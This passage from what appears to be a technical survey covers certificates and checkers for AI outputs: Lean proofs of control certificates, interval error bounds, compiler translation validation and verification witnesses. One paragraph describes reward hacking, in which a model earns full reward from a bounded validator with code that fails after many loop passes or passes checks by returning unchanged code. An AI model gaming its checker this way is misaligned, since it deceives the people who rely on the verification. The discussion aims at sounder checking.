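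Detailed error messages greatly helped the model repair failed Lean proofs. Of 26 obligations whose first proof failed, the model repaired 1 when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw output, and 21 when given an organised report that also suggested existing lemmas.

Five earlier systems verified, by their own standards, 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them supports, but only 11 of those 19 results passed a strict check under exact conditions. Of the other eight, four were only δ-satisfiable and four failed a stricter sum-of-squares check. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 problems but missed two that the earlier systems had solved.

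SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations in the full run, and LLM2Cert accepts an answer of "unsatisfiable" from them as proof. The trusted base therefore includes several large solvers as well as Lean's small kernel. Philipp found wrong answers from Z3, although in unusual settings, and this is a reason to want proof logs here too.

### What DynaCertBench leaves out

Cao and colleagues started from 233 published problems and removed 153, most of them duplicates, close variants or systems with a hidden simple structure. They removed 54 of BarrierBench's 100 problems because they had such a structure, for example because the controller cancels the difficult terms. The 90% success rate on BarrierBench is therefore partly due to easy problems.

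The problem set also leaves out random disturbances and systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bouncing ball or a robot's foot striking the ground. Only 25 problems have five or more variables, and 18 of those are the authors' own extensions or inventions. The new systems have at most ten variables. For the published problems, the model may have been trained on their certificates.

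The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model recognises an unstable or unsafe system. Each LLM2Cert run ends either with a verified certificate or without an answer. Of the 24 unsolved cases, 10 ended because a Lean call or the whole run timed out, and 6 never produced a readable proposal, so a failed run is weak evidence that a system is unstable or unsafe. The score also doesn't depend on how much of the state space a certificate covers, so a barrier that protects a tiny region counts as much as one that protects a large region.

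### From the model to the machine

The equations are part of the specification, and no real machine follows them exactly. Friction changes with temperature, sensors are noisy, motors respond late, and a digital controller updates its output only at intervals. A Lean proof that W′ > 0 is exact for the equations but does not account for these differences.

A certificate with a margin can tolerate some modelling errors. Suppose the real velocity in LLM2Cert's example differs from the modelled one by a vector of length at most d. On the unit circle the gradient of W has length 2, so the error changes W′ by at most 2d. Since W′ was at least 0.3, the barrier still holds if d is less than 0.15. In the first example, V′ was −2r² at distance r from the origin, and an error of length d adds at most 2rd. Trajectories still move inwards as long as r > d, but they may never settle at the origin.

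Engineers can also put the uncertainty into the specification by asking for one certificate that holds for every mass or friction coefficient in a given range. DynaCertBench includes some such problems. The range, like the bound of 0.15, has to come from measurements of the machine.

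## Rigorous error bounds for numerical answers

The certificates described so far prove exact statements, even where a solver found them with rounded arithmetic. In most scientific computing, the answer itself is rounded. A computer usually stores a number with 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, so it has to round √2 and 1/10, and it rounds again after almost every operation. The answer 1.4142135623730951 for √2 is wrong if the specification requires equality, so a useful certificate has to prove a bound on the error instead.

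This case fits the more general definition of a self-proving model, which allows approximate answers. A loss function measures how far an answer is from correct, and the answer counts as correct if its loss is at most a chosen threshold. For √2, the loss of y might be |y − √2| and the threshold 10⁻¹⁰. Soundness then concerns only answers whose loss exceeds the threshold. The checker can't compute the loss without the exact answer, but it can prove an upper bound on the loss.

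### Two checks that don't bound the error

One common check is to repeat the computation with more digits. Rump (2010), in a survey of verification methods, gives an expression for which this fails:

333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b), with a = 77617 and b = 33096.

An IBM mainframe of the 1980s computed this expression as 1.1726… with 8, 17 and 34 digits of precision. The true value is −0.8273…. The terms before the last fraction should add up to −2, but the huge terms cancelled to 0 at all three precisions.

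Another check is to substitute the answer into the problem and compute the residual, the amount by which the answer fails to satisfy it. The system x + y = 2, x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 has the solution (1, 1). The point (2, 0) satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, but both its coordinates are off by 1.

### Interval arithmetic with outward rounding

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. The basic rules are:

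- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

Division works like multiplication, provided the divisor doesn't contain 0. With outward rounding, the computer rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. If it keeps four digits after the decimal point, 1/3 becomes [0.3333, 0.3334], and three times that is [0.9999, 1.0002], which contains 1. Standard processors can round in either direction, so these operations need no special hardware.

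The computed interval always contains the true value, but it may be much too wide. For x in [1, 3], the expression x² − 4x gives [1, 9] − [4, 12] = [−11, 5]. Writing the same function as (x − 2)² − 4 gives [−4, −3], which is its exact range. The first range is too wide because the rules treat the two occurrences of x as independent numbers. If each variable occurs only once, the range is exact apart from rounding.

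### The interval Newton step for √2

Newton's method improves an estimate x of a root by replacing it with x − f(x)/f′(x). Rump applies this formula directly to intervals for f(x) = x² − 2, and five steps widen [1.4, 1.5] to [−12.2, 8.5]. The interval widens because x occurs several times in the formula and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as independent.

The interval version instead evaluates f at a single point m and uses the interval X only for the slope:

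N = m − f(m)/f′(X).

Take X = [1, 2] and m = 1.5. Then f(m) = 0.25 and f′(X) = 2·[1, 2] = [2, 4], so

N = 1.5 − 0.25/[2, 4] = 1.5 − [0.0625, 0.125] = [1.375, 1.4375].

This interval lies inside [1, 2], which proves that [1, 2] contains exactly one root. The function equals 0.25 at 1.5, and its slope is between 2 and 4 throughout [1, 2], so it must reach zero between 0.0625 and 0.125 to the left of 1.5. It has no second root in [1, 2] because it keeps rising.

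Repeating the step from the midpoint of the new interval gives about [1.41406, 1.41442]. After four steps in all, Rump's program places √2 between 1.41421356237309 and 1.41421356237310.

The same formula can prove that an interval contains no root. For X = [1.5, 2] and m = 1.75, N is about [1.396, 1.484]. Any root in X would also have to lie in N, and the two intervals don't overlap.

### Linear systems from an approximate inverse

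To bound the error of an approximate solution x̃ of Ax = b, the checker can use a matrix R that is roughly the inverse of A. Let e be the unknown error A⁻¹b − x̃, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

R(b − Ax̃) = RAe = e − (I − RA)e.

If ‖I − RA‖ < 1, it follows that A is invertible and

‖e‖ ≤ ‖R(b − Ax̃)‖ / (1 − ‖I − RA‖).

Here ‖ ‖ is the largest absolute value of any entry for a vector, and the largest sum of absolute values in any row for a matrix. The checker evaluates the right side in interval arithmetic. R can come from any source, since a bad R only loosens the bound or makes the test fail.

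In the two-equation example, the exact inverse has rows (10001, −10000) and (−10000, 10000). It turns the residual (0, 0.0001) of the point (2, 0) into (−1, 1), so the bound is 1, which equals the error. If R contains 10000 in place of 10001, ‖I − RA‖ is 2 and the test fails.

Rump's standard algorithm uses a refined version of this test. For systems of 100 to 2,000 equations, it took 6.4 to 7.7 times as long as solving the system by ordinary Gaussian elimination. When the coefficients were intervals, it took 8.2 to 10.4 times as long.

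For large sparse systems, in which most coefficients are zero, this method is usually impractical because the inverse has few zeros. Another method works if the matrix is symmetric and positive definite. On a standard example with up to 250,000 unknowns, it took about 4 to 5 times as long as the plain solution. Rump listed general sparse systems as a major open problem in 2010.

### Safe bounds for linear programs

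Most linear programming solvers return rounded multipliers. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) shows how to compute a valid bound on the optimal value from them despite the rounding, if every variable has a known finite range.

The earlier example was to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0, with exact multipliers (2, 0, 1) and a maximum of 11. Suppose a solver returns (1.999, 0, 1) instead. The combined constraint is then 2.999x + 1.999y ≤ 10.996. The objective exceeds the left-hand side by 0.001x + 0.001y, which is at most 0.005 because the constraints imply x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2. Adding 0.005 to 10.996 gives a valid bound of 11.001. Without this correction the bound would be too low, since the objective reaches 11 at (3, 1).

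In general, for any nonnegative multipliers λ and upper limits u on the variables,

cᵀx ≤ λᵀb + max(c − Aᵀλ, 0)ᵀu.

When all variables have finite limits, computing the bound takes on the order of n² operations, according to Keil's *Verified Linear Programming*. This is comparable to one matrix-vector multiplication, so it adds little to the work of solving the program. If a variable has no upper limit, even a tiny shortfall in its coefficient makes the bound infinite. One can then try to repair the multipliers to satisfy the dual constraints exactly. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* does this with a projection and a shift, and reports that this is faster than solving a series of linear programs exactly.

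Safe bounds matter most when some variables must be whole numbers. The solver then splits the problem into cases and discards a case when a bound shows it can't contain a better solution. A slightly wrong bound can make the solver discard the optimum. Neumaier and Shcherbina give an example on which many leading solvers of the time failed.

Their own paper contained sign errors, which Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues reported years later in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*. On one small minimisation problem with an optimum of −18,000, the published scheme gave a supposedly rigorous lower bound of about −3,023, which is above the optimum. The corrected scheme gave −18,963. Dozens of papers had cited the original without reporting the problem, and Guilbeau and colleagues noticed it only when their own software produced contradictions. The trusted base includes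 such formulas, so they need machine-checked proofs too.

### Newton–Kantorovich proofs for differential equations

The solution of a differential equation is a function, so a computer can only store an approximation made up of finitely many numbers. *Extreme flows* (2026) explains that a computer-assisted proof has to bound both the error from this truncation and the rounding errors.

Even an exact solution of a discretized equation can be spurious. Rump gives an example for the equation −Δu = u² on a rectangle, which models a heated metal band. The discretized equation on a 64 × 32 grid has an asymmetric solution, but the only nonzero solution of the original equation is symmetric.

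The Newton–Kantorovich theorem gives conditions under which a true solution must exist near an approximate one. Write the problem as F(u) = 0 and let û be the approximation. The theorem uses two numbers:

- α is at least the size of the first Newton step, ‖F′(û)⁻¹F(û)‖.
- ω limits how fast the derivative changes near û: ‖F′(û)⁻¹(F′(v) − F′(w))‖ ≤ ω‖v − w‖.

If αω ≤ 1/2, there is exactly one solution within the distance

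ρ = (1 − √(1 − 2αω))/ω

of û. For x² − 2 and û = 1.5, the Newton step is 0.25/3, so α = 1/12. The derivative is 2x, so ω = 2/3. Then αω = 1/18 and ρ is about 0.0858, which is exactly the distance from 1.5 to √2.

For a differential equation, the hard part is bounding the inverse F′(û)⁻¹, which acts on infinitely many dimensions. Rump's survey describes a method that bounds the inverse of a finite matrix in interval arithmetic and shows that the truncated part is too small to matter. It applies this to

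−u″ = (x + 2)³u³ − cos 2πx, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

Ordinary Newton iterations from three starting points gave three approximate solutions. With 65 grid points, αω was 0.85 and 0.59 for two of them, so the proof failed. With 129 points, all three values were below 0.19. The error bounds were at most 0.0024, much smaller than the differences between the approximations, so the equation has at least three solutions. Rump didn't know whether there are more.

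### A water wave found by a neural network

A neural network can supply the approximation û. In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) looked for tall waves that travel at constant speed under gravity and surface tension. They trained small networks to reduce the residual of the wave equation, without any example solutions. By starting from a known type of wave and varying the surface tension, they found wave shapes that they believe nobody had computed before.

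They then selected one candidate for certification and used further networks to correct its remaining error. Finally, they converted it to a cosine series and refined it with some Newton steps. The largest sampled residual fell from about 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻¹⁴, so the final precision is partly due to conventional methods. The result is a fixed sum of a constant and 150 cosines, which the checker can examine without the networks.

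The program used interval arithmetic to prove that the residual of this sum is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ at every point, including those between the grid points. One term of the equation contains a square root, so its cosine series is infinite. The program bounds the omitted terms and also proves that the quantity it divides by is never zero.

This is a theorem about the residual, and Shavit and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that an exact wave exists nearby. Proving that would also require bounds on the inverse of the linearised equation and on how fast the derivative changes, as in the Newton–Kantorovich theorem. They mention earlier work by Tanaka and Yatabe that combined neural approximations with interval-based verification for ordinary differential equations.

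A language model helped write both the interval program and a Lean proof of the argument. Shavit and colleagues say the result doesn't depend on the model's reliability, but this is only partly convincing. Lean takes the interval bounds as inputs and doesn't recompute them, so a bug in the hundreds of lines of interval code could go unnoticed.

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) describes a certificate that needs only the output and bounds its error against the specification, whereas some other methods analyse a network's weights to bound what it can output. The certificate suits a self-proving model better because the checker can treat the model as a black box.

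### What the model writes and what the checker recomputes

In all these methods, the model's main contribution is a good approximation.

| Problem | The model writes | The checker recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Root of an equation | an approximate root and an interval around it | the function at one point and the range of its slope |
| Linear system | an approximate solution, and perhaps R | the residual and I − RA |
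| Linear program | a solution and rounded multipliers | the constraints, the shortfall and the bound |
| Differential equation | coefficients of an approximate solution | the residual, the bound on the inverse and ω |

Small mistakes matter less in error-bound certificates than in other certificates. One wrong digit in a Bézout coefficient invalidates the proof, but a slightly wrong multiplier only loosens the bound, and the answer fails only if the bound exceeds the user's threshold.

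A model helps little with dense linear systems. For 1,000 equations, R has a million entries, far too many to write out token by token. The checker could compute R itself, but multiplying R by A already takes about three times as much arithmetic as Gaussian elimination. Models can help more where good approximations are hard to find, as with the water wave. Its 151 coefficients would easily fit in a language model's output, but finding them took a long numerical search.

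### Where the bounds become useless

Overestimation can make a bound useless even for a short formula. Rump gives a function of one variable whose largest value on [0, 4] is about 6.72, but direct interval evaluation gives an upper bound of 3.9 × 10¹³. Splitting the interval into pieces and checking the sign of the slope lowered the bound to 6.83 with 159 evaluations. The excess also builds up in long computations. When Rump replaced every operation in Gaussian elimination with its interval version, the method failed on 96% of random systems of 60 equations and on all random systems of 70.

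Ill-conditioned problems, in which small changes to the input greatly change the answer, are hard for any method that rounds. The condition number measures this sensitivity. If it is 10ᵏ, a computation with 16 digits can guarantee only about 16 − k correct digits. Rump's example is a 9 × 9 matrix with entries 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/81, whose condition number is about 5 × 10¹⁴. The nine unknowns all equal 1. The simple test above gave an interval about 0.31 wide for each of them, and it gave no bound for the 10 × 10 version.

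Higher precision helps with such matrices, but it doesn't let an interval method prove that a matrix has no inverse. Every interval around a matrix that has no inverse also contains invertible matrices, so the proof needs exact arithmetic. A checker that uses only intervals is therefore sound but not complete.

Claims about a whole region are hard to certify in high dimensions. To certify a global minimum, the checker has to rule out better points everywhere else in the region. In *Mathematically Rigorous Global Optimization in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Rump says the main difficulty is proving that a box contains no solution. Splitting each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two variables but ten billion for ten. Good bounds can eliminate large boxes at once, but that depends on the function.

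Long time spans are difficult because each step starts from the enclosure produced by the previous one. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and the checker encloses the possible states in an upright square. The smallest upright square that contains the rotated one is √2 times as wide. After 20 steps, the enclosure is 1,024 times as wide as the original, although the true set of states hasn't grown. Rotating the coordinates along with the square avoids this extra growth in simple cases, but Rump still described long-term integration as an open problem in 2010. In chaotic systems, the true set of states also grows exponentially, so even a perfect enclosure soon becomes too wide to be useful.

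## Checking a compiler's output instead of the compiler

A compiler's output is a program, and it is correct only if it does what the source code specifies on every input. Testing can't establish this, since even a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed proving correctness separately for each compilation. After every run of the compiler, a second program, called a validator, tries to prove that the output correctly implements the source code. If it can't, it looks for an input on which the two behave differently.

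The alternative is to prove once that the compiler is correct for all source programs. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and others, has a machine-checked proof of this kind. Pnueli and colleagues objected that having to redo the proof after even a minor change to a compiler discourages improvements. LLVM, the framework behind many C, C++, Rust and Swift compilers, had about 2.6 million lines of code in 2021 and changes constantly. A validator checks only the compiler's input and output, so most of those changes don't affect it.

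One can also combine the two approaches. Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy wrote validators for two of CompCert's optimisations and proved the validators correct. As *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) notes, an unverified optimisation can therefore be part of a verified compiler. If the validator rejects a result, the compiler can keep the unoptimised code. The optimiser could equally be a language model.

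### Refinement and an 8-bit example

Let x be an unsigned 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, with results that wrap around at 256. Suppose a compiler replaces x·2 with x ≪ 1, which shifts the bits of x one place to the left. The validator asks an SMT solver for an x that satisfies

x·2 ≠ x ≪ 1.

The solver can translate both sides into circuits on the eight bits of x and build a formula that is satisfiable only if some x makes their outputs differ. Both circuits move every bit one place to the left and drop the top bit, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the replacement is valid.

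Now suppose the compiler replaces (x + x)/2 with x. The formula (x + x)/2 ≠ x has solutions, such as x = 200, where the sum 400 wraps around to 144 and half of that is 72. The replacement is wrong for every x from 128 upwards.

The same replacement can be valid if overflow is undefined. LLVM lets a program mark an addition as one that never overflows. If it does overflow, the result is "poison", a special value that spreads to results computed from it. If x + x is marked this way, the original returns poison for x = 200, and the compiler may replace poison with any value, including 200. For x below 128, both versions return x. The reverse replacement is still invalid, because it would turn an ordinary 200 into poison.

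Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, explain that compilers often change the meaning of code in permitted ways like this, so their validator tests for refinement instead of equality. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state three rules, which must hold for every input:

- If the original triggers immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, the optimised version may do anything.
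- If the original returns poison, the optimised version may return any value but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the original returns an ordinary value, the optimised version must return the same value, also without triggering immediate undefined behaviour.

The solver looks for an input that breaks one of these rules, and the validator accepts the optimisation if there is none.

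### Simulation relations for loops

A loop can run any number of times, so comparing a single pass through it is not enough. A simulation relation pairs points in the original program with points in the optimised one and, for each pair, gives equations between their variables.

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, gives the example of a loop that stores g·i + 3 in a[i] for i from 0 to n − 1. The optimised loop avoids the multiplication by keeping a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g after each pass. The relation pairs the starts of the two loop bodies and states that both loops have the same counter i and that r = g·i + 3. The proof has three steps:

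1. On the first pass i = 0 and r = 3, so the equation holds.
2. If it holds at the start of a pass, both loops store the same value in the same place. Then i and r become i + 1 and r + g, and g·(i + 1) + 3 = r + g, so it holds at the start of the next pass too.
3. Both loops compare the same counter with the same n, so they stop after the same pass.

None of these steps contains a loop, so a solver can check each one as an ordinary formula. The second step assumes that storing a value in a[i] doesn't change g. An index outside the array could overwrite g, but C leaves the behaviour of such a program undefined, so the compiler and the validator may both ignore that case.

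Suitable points to pair can be hard to find. Pnueli and colleagues validated translations from Signal, a language whose programs advance in steps, into C loops. Partway through a pass through the loop, the C variables may not match any state of the Signal program, so they compared the two programs at one point near the end of each pass. Their method could find the equations automatically because the compiler always produced loops with the same structure. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs. Some optimisations also change the structure of the loops, and *VOC* (Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues, 2003) uses special rules for these.

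### Necula's validator for GCC

Necula built a validator for the GNU C compiler, GCC, that compares the program before and after each pass and infers the simulation relation without help from the compiler. It has about 10,500 lines of code, roughly as many as a typical GCC pass. He ran it while GCC compiled itself and the Linux kernel, 8,536 functions in all. Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself, or about eight times as long including the time to write out and read the intermediate code.

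Necula tested whether the validator could find real bugs by running it with an older version of GCC on programs known to trigger errors in two of the compiler's passes. The validator raised an alarm for both errors, but for one of them it also raised three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines. Most optimisations caused few false alarms, but some caused one in about 10% of functions. Compiler developers have to investigate each alarm by hand, whereas if a model had written the optimised code, a false alarm would only mean keeping the original.

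### Alive2 for LLVM

Alive2's developers made the opposite trade-off, accepting that it would miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to compare pairs of functions in LLVM's intermediate code, the form in which LLVM optimises programs. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran it on the roughly 36,000 functions in LLVM's unit tests that exercise such optimisations. This took about two and a half hours on an eight-core machine and found 121 violations of refinement, some of them caused by bugs in Alive2 or by tests designed to fail. The team reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 by publication, partly with the team's patches.

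One of these bugs involved adding four signed 8-bit numbers, which range from −128 to 127. LLVM reordered the additions but kept the flags that mark them as never overflowing. With the inputs 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original order gives running totals of 0, 100 and 0. The optimised code adds the first and third numbers, and their sum of 200 overflows, so it returns poison. The fix was to remove the flags.

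Alive2 checks loops by copying the loop body a fixed number of times, so it misses any error that appears only after more iterations. Checking vectorisation, which processes several array elements at once, may need up to 64 copies. Pointers are difficult too. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that the validator must assume any read or write could affect any live object unless it knows otherwise, which gives the solver a huge number of cases.

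Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 known bugs to measure what it misses, and it found 29. It missed five because it assumed that calling a function never changes the caller's local variables. Of the other two, one needed about 65,000 passes through a loop and one involved an infinite loop.

Alive2 also checks only one function at a time and, as of 2021, didn't support exceptions, function pointers or volatile variables. It compares the final states of two functions, so its proofs don't cover what another thread might see or change while they run. The step from intermediate code to machine code needs a different validator, such as Dynamo, which compares LLVM code with x86 assembly.

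Because of these limits, a validator can leave much of an ordinary program unchecked. When LLVM compiled five applications, including the database SQLite, it produced about 24,400 pairs of functions that differed before and after optimisation. Alive2 proved 5,364 correct and found 84 violations. It ran out of time or memory on 5,934 and found unsupported features in 12,840. Giving Z3 five minutes per query instead of one raised the number of proofs by less than 5%. Later versions of Alive2 may do better.

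The trusted base includes Alive2's 23,000 lines of code and Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make it give wrong answers.

### Hints that a compiler or a model can supply

Necula's validator and Alive2 have to find the proof themselves, but the optimiser often already has the information needed to justify its change. Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) propose that the optimiser write out the simulation relation each time it runs, so that the validator doesn't have to infer it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) applied a related approach, called credible compilation, to LLVM.

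Adding such hints to an existing compiler means changing each pass. A language model could instead write them next to the new code. In Necula's example, it would only need to identify the two loop bodies and write the equation r = g·i + 3. For a vectorised loop, it could also give the number of iterations of the old loop that correspond to one iteration of the new one. Other useful hints are loop invariants, algebraic identities that the solver wouldn't find quickly, and reasons why two pointers can't refer to the same object. If a hint is wrong, the proof fails and the user keeps the old code.

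### Lean proofs written by a language model

Trivet, Liao and colleagues' system, uses a language model for most of the difficult reasoning. An ordinary program first states the refinement theorem in Lean and splits the proof into cases according to when the original code is undefined. It proves the routine cases and leaves the rest as gaps for GPT-5.5 to fill. In parallel, the model looks for a counterexample, and Trivet turns any valid one into a Lean proof that refinement fails. The final check confirms that a refinement proof has no gaps, uses only standard axioms and leaves the theorem unchanged.

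For example, one transformation removes a loop. The original divides n by a, repeatedly subtracts b from the quotient, and counts the subtractions. The optimised code divides n by a·b directly. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the original starts from 33 and can subtract 4 eight times, and 100/12 rounded down is also 8. If x is what remains after q subtractions, the model's invariant is

q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋.

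Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so q + ⌊x/b⌋ stays the same. When x falls below b, ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q is the answer. This proof covers any number of passes through the loop, whereas Alive2 would stop at its limit.

The test set has 148 transformations based on real LLVM code, half of them invalid. Some have fixed widths, such as 32 bits, and the rest make claims about all permitted widths, which must be proved or refuted with a counterexample. Both systems had two hours per transformation.

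| Transformations | Trivet settled | Alive2 settled |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, no loop, fixed width | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Valid, no loop, any width | 30 of 30 | not supported |
| Invalid, no loop, fixed width | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Invalid, no loop, any width | 30 of 30 | not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 of 14 | bounded checks only |
| Invalid, with a loop | 13 of 14 | bounded checks only |

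Liao and colleagues chose half of the fixed-width cases without loops because Alive2 couldn't settle them in ten seconds, so the comparison favours Trivet. On the 15 easy valid cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average. Of the 15 hard valid cases, Alive2 proved only 5, while Trivet proved all of them. One hard case is the claim that (x/y)·y ≤ x for unsigned 32-bit numbers, where the division rounds down. This is obvious algebraically, and Trivet proved it in under six minutes, but Alive2 was still working on it after two hours because its solver has to reason about large circuits for multiplication and division.

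Without the ordinary program that prepares the proof, the model proved 26 fewer cases. On the cases it could prove either way, the program cut the average cost by 88%. Trivet supports only integer instructions and one simple kind of loop, with no memory access or floating-point numbers. It could therefore replace Alive2 on some hard cases, but not on most of a typical program.

### Models that rewrite code

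In Trivet, the model writes the proof of a transformation that someone else proposed. In other systems, the model writes the new code and a validator accepts or rejects it. LLM-Vectorizer (2025) used GPT-4 to vectorise loops from a standard benchmark, and Alive2 verified 38.2% of the results within its bounds. Alive2 often runs out of time on vectorised code, so the remaining results were not all wrong. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

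A model can propose a general rule as well as a single rewrite. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses a model to generalise optimisations of short instruction sequences. Alive2 checks that the generalised versions are correct, and a processor simulator estimates whether they are faster. Both tests are necessary because code can be a correct refinement without being any faster. A model that returned the original code unchanged would pass every correctness check, so its Verifiability would be 100% even though it improved nothing.

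Validators can also provide the reward for training. LLM-VeriOpt, cited in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), uses verification to guide reinforcement learning for compiler optimisation. Like any faulty checker, a bounded validator is a risky source of reward because it can accept incorrect code. If the validator copies each loop 64 times, a model can earn the full reward with code that fails on the hundredth pass. An occasional check with a larger bound, or with an inductive proof like Trivet's, would help reveal such errors.

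Replacing the validator with a model removes the guarantee. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models on a formal tool's results to predict whether a transformation is correct in cases that such tools handle poorly. These predictions may help developers decide where to look for bugs, but they aren't certificates.

### Software-verification witnesses

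A translation validator compares two programs. Software verifiers compare one program with a specification, such as "this error is never reached", and can support their verdicts with witnesses in a standard format, which other tools called witness validators then check. GPT-5's descriptions of infinite runs were witnesses of this kind, and most of them failed their check.

*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a short C program as an example. The variable a starts at 1, and b is an input. While a ≤ b, the program reads a new value for a, replaces b with (b + 1) mod 3, and reports an error if a + b = 5. The inputs 1 and 3 are enough to show that the program can fail. The loop starts because 1 ≤ 1, then a becomes 3 and b becomes 2, which add up to 5. A witness validator can confirm this by following a single run.

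A witness for a correct program usually contains loop invariants, like those that Horn-clause solvers use to certify safe programs. The witness validator still has to prove these invariants, which can be hard for complicated programs, so it may reject a correct witness or fail to reach a verdict on it. Many validators are full software verifiers, which makes the trusted base much larger than for an LRAT checker.

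Witnesses are especially useful when a verifier works on a translated version of the program. CPV, built by Chien and colleagues, translates C programs into circuit descriptions and passes them to tools designed for hardware. It could translate more than 70% of over 16,000 competition tasks, and it solved more tasks than four of the five established verifiers it was compared with. When a hardware tool finds an error, CPV translates the counterexample back into a witness for the C program. A validator that runs the witness on the original code will catch a false alarm caused by a translation mistake.

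A witness for a bug must apply to the user's complete program. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI-generated report of a buffer overflow in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The code in question uses a helper function to check the length of a string before copying it. Someone who couldn't see the helper could write a version that returns the wrong length, and the copy would then overflow. The resulting program does fail when run, but cURL's own helper returns the correct length, so the reported bug doesn't exist.

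## Special-purpose certificates compared with general formal proofs

An odd-set cover can prove only that no matching in a given graph exceeds a certain size. Lean can express almost any mathematical claim, and the same small kernel checks every proof. Developers could train a model to write either odd-set covers or Lean proofs.

### One matching, two proofs

Suppose a graph has a central vertex h, three separate triangles, and an edge from h to one corner of each triangle, for a total of 10 vertices and 12 edges. One four-edge matching consists of an edge from h to a triangle, the opposite edge of that triangle, and one edge from each of the other two triangles. A matching on ten vertices could have up to five edges, so to prove that four is the maximum, the model has to show that five is impossible.

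The model's certificate consists of the four matching edges and a label for each of the ten vertices. Vertex h gets label 1, and the corners of the three triangles get labels 2, 3 and 4, one label per triangle. Every edge of the graph either touches h or joins two vertices with the same label. A matching can therefore have at most 1 + ⌊3/2⌋ + ⌊3/2⌋ + ⌊3/2⌋ = 4 edges, so this one is optimal.

In Lean, the model could prove as follows that a matching has at most four edges. A triangle has three corners, so its own edges can match only two of them, and the third can be matched only to h. Since h can be matched to only one corner, at least two triangles have an unmatched corner. At most eight vertices are therefore matched, which gives at most four edges.

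This argument shows that with k triangles, the largest matching has k + 1 edges. A single Lean proof can establish this for every k, whereas an odd-set cover applies to only one graph.

Certificates have the advantage in length and checking time. For a graph with n vertices, the model writes at most n/2 edges and n labels, and the checker makes a few passes over the graph. A Lean proof is short only if someone finds a pattern like the one above. For a large graph without a pattern, the obvious Lean proof establishes Edmonds' bound and then supplies the labels, so it contains the certificate.

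Whether special-purpose certificates or general formal proofs need the smaller trusted base depends on how many kinds of problem the user has. LEDA's matching checker fits on a page, which is much less code than Lean's kernel. But planarity, shortest paths and linear programming each need another checker, while Lean's kernel can check proofs about all of them.

Errors are easier to interpret in a certificate than in a formal proof. LEDA's checker reports whether a label is out of range, an edge is uncovered or the bound doesn't match. Lean also identifies the failed step, but the claim may still be true and the proof may only lack a lemma.

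Training data for certificates is easy to generate, because Edmonds' algorithm can label as many random graphs as we like. Lean provers learn from a large but finite library of human proofs and from their own successful attempts. But Lean's kernel can supply the reward for any subject, while Zeng and colleagues had to build the checkers for their 400 kinds of problem by hand.

### Verified checkers for LEDA

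If the checker is formally proved correct once, short certificates can provide formal guarantees. For maximum matching, the proof must show that whenever the checker accepts a graph, a matching and a labelling, the matching is as large as possible. Each accepted certificate then yields a theorem about its graph, and the model writes only edges and labels.

Mehlhorn and a colleague tried to verify LEDA's checkers around 2000 and failed. About a decade later, Alkassar and colleagues succeeded by dividing the work between VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, and Isabelle/HOL, an interactive prover better suited to mathematics. To use VCC, the programmer adds comments stating what each function and loop must guarantee, and VCC passes the resulting formulas to the solver Z3.

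The group used VCC to prove that each checker accepts exactly the certificates that satisfy the witness predicate, and Isabelle to prove that the predicate implies a correct answer. They translated the definitions from VCC to Isabelle by hand, then gave VCC the proved implication as an axiom.

They did this for connected graphs, shortest paths and matchings. The matching checker took 124 lines of C, 263 lines of annotations and 560 lines of Isabelle. The hardest part was proving that the sum of the label counts never overflows, which took more work than proving that the sum is correct. VCC checked all three programs in 10 seconds, and Isabelle took less than a minute. Developing the method and finishing the first example had taken several months.

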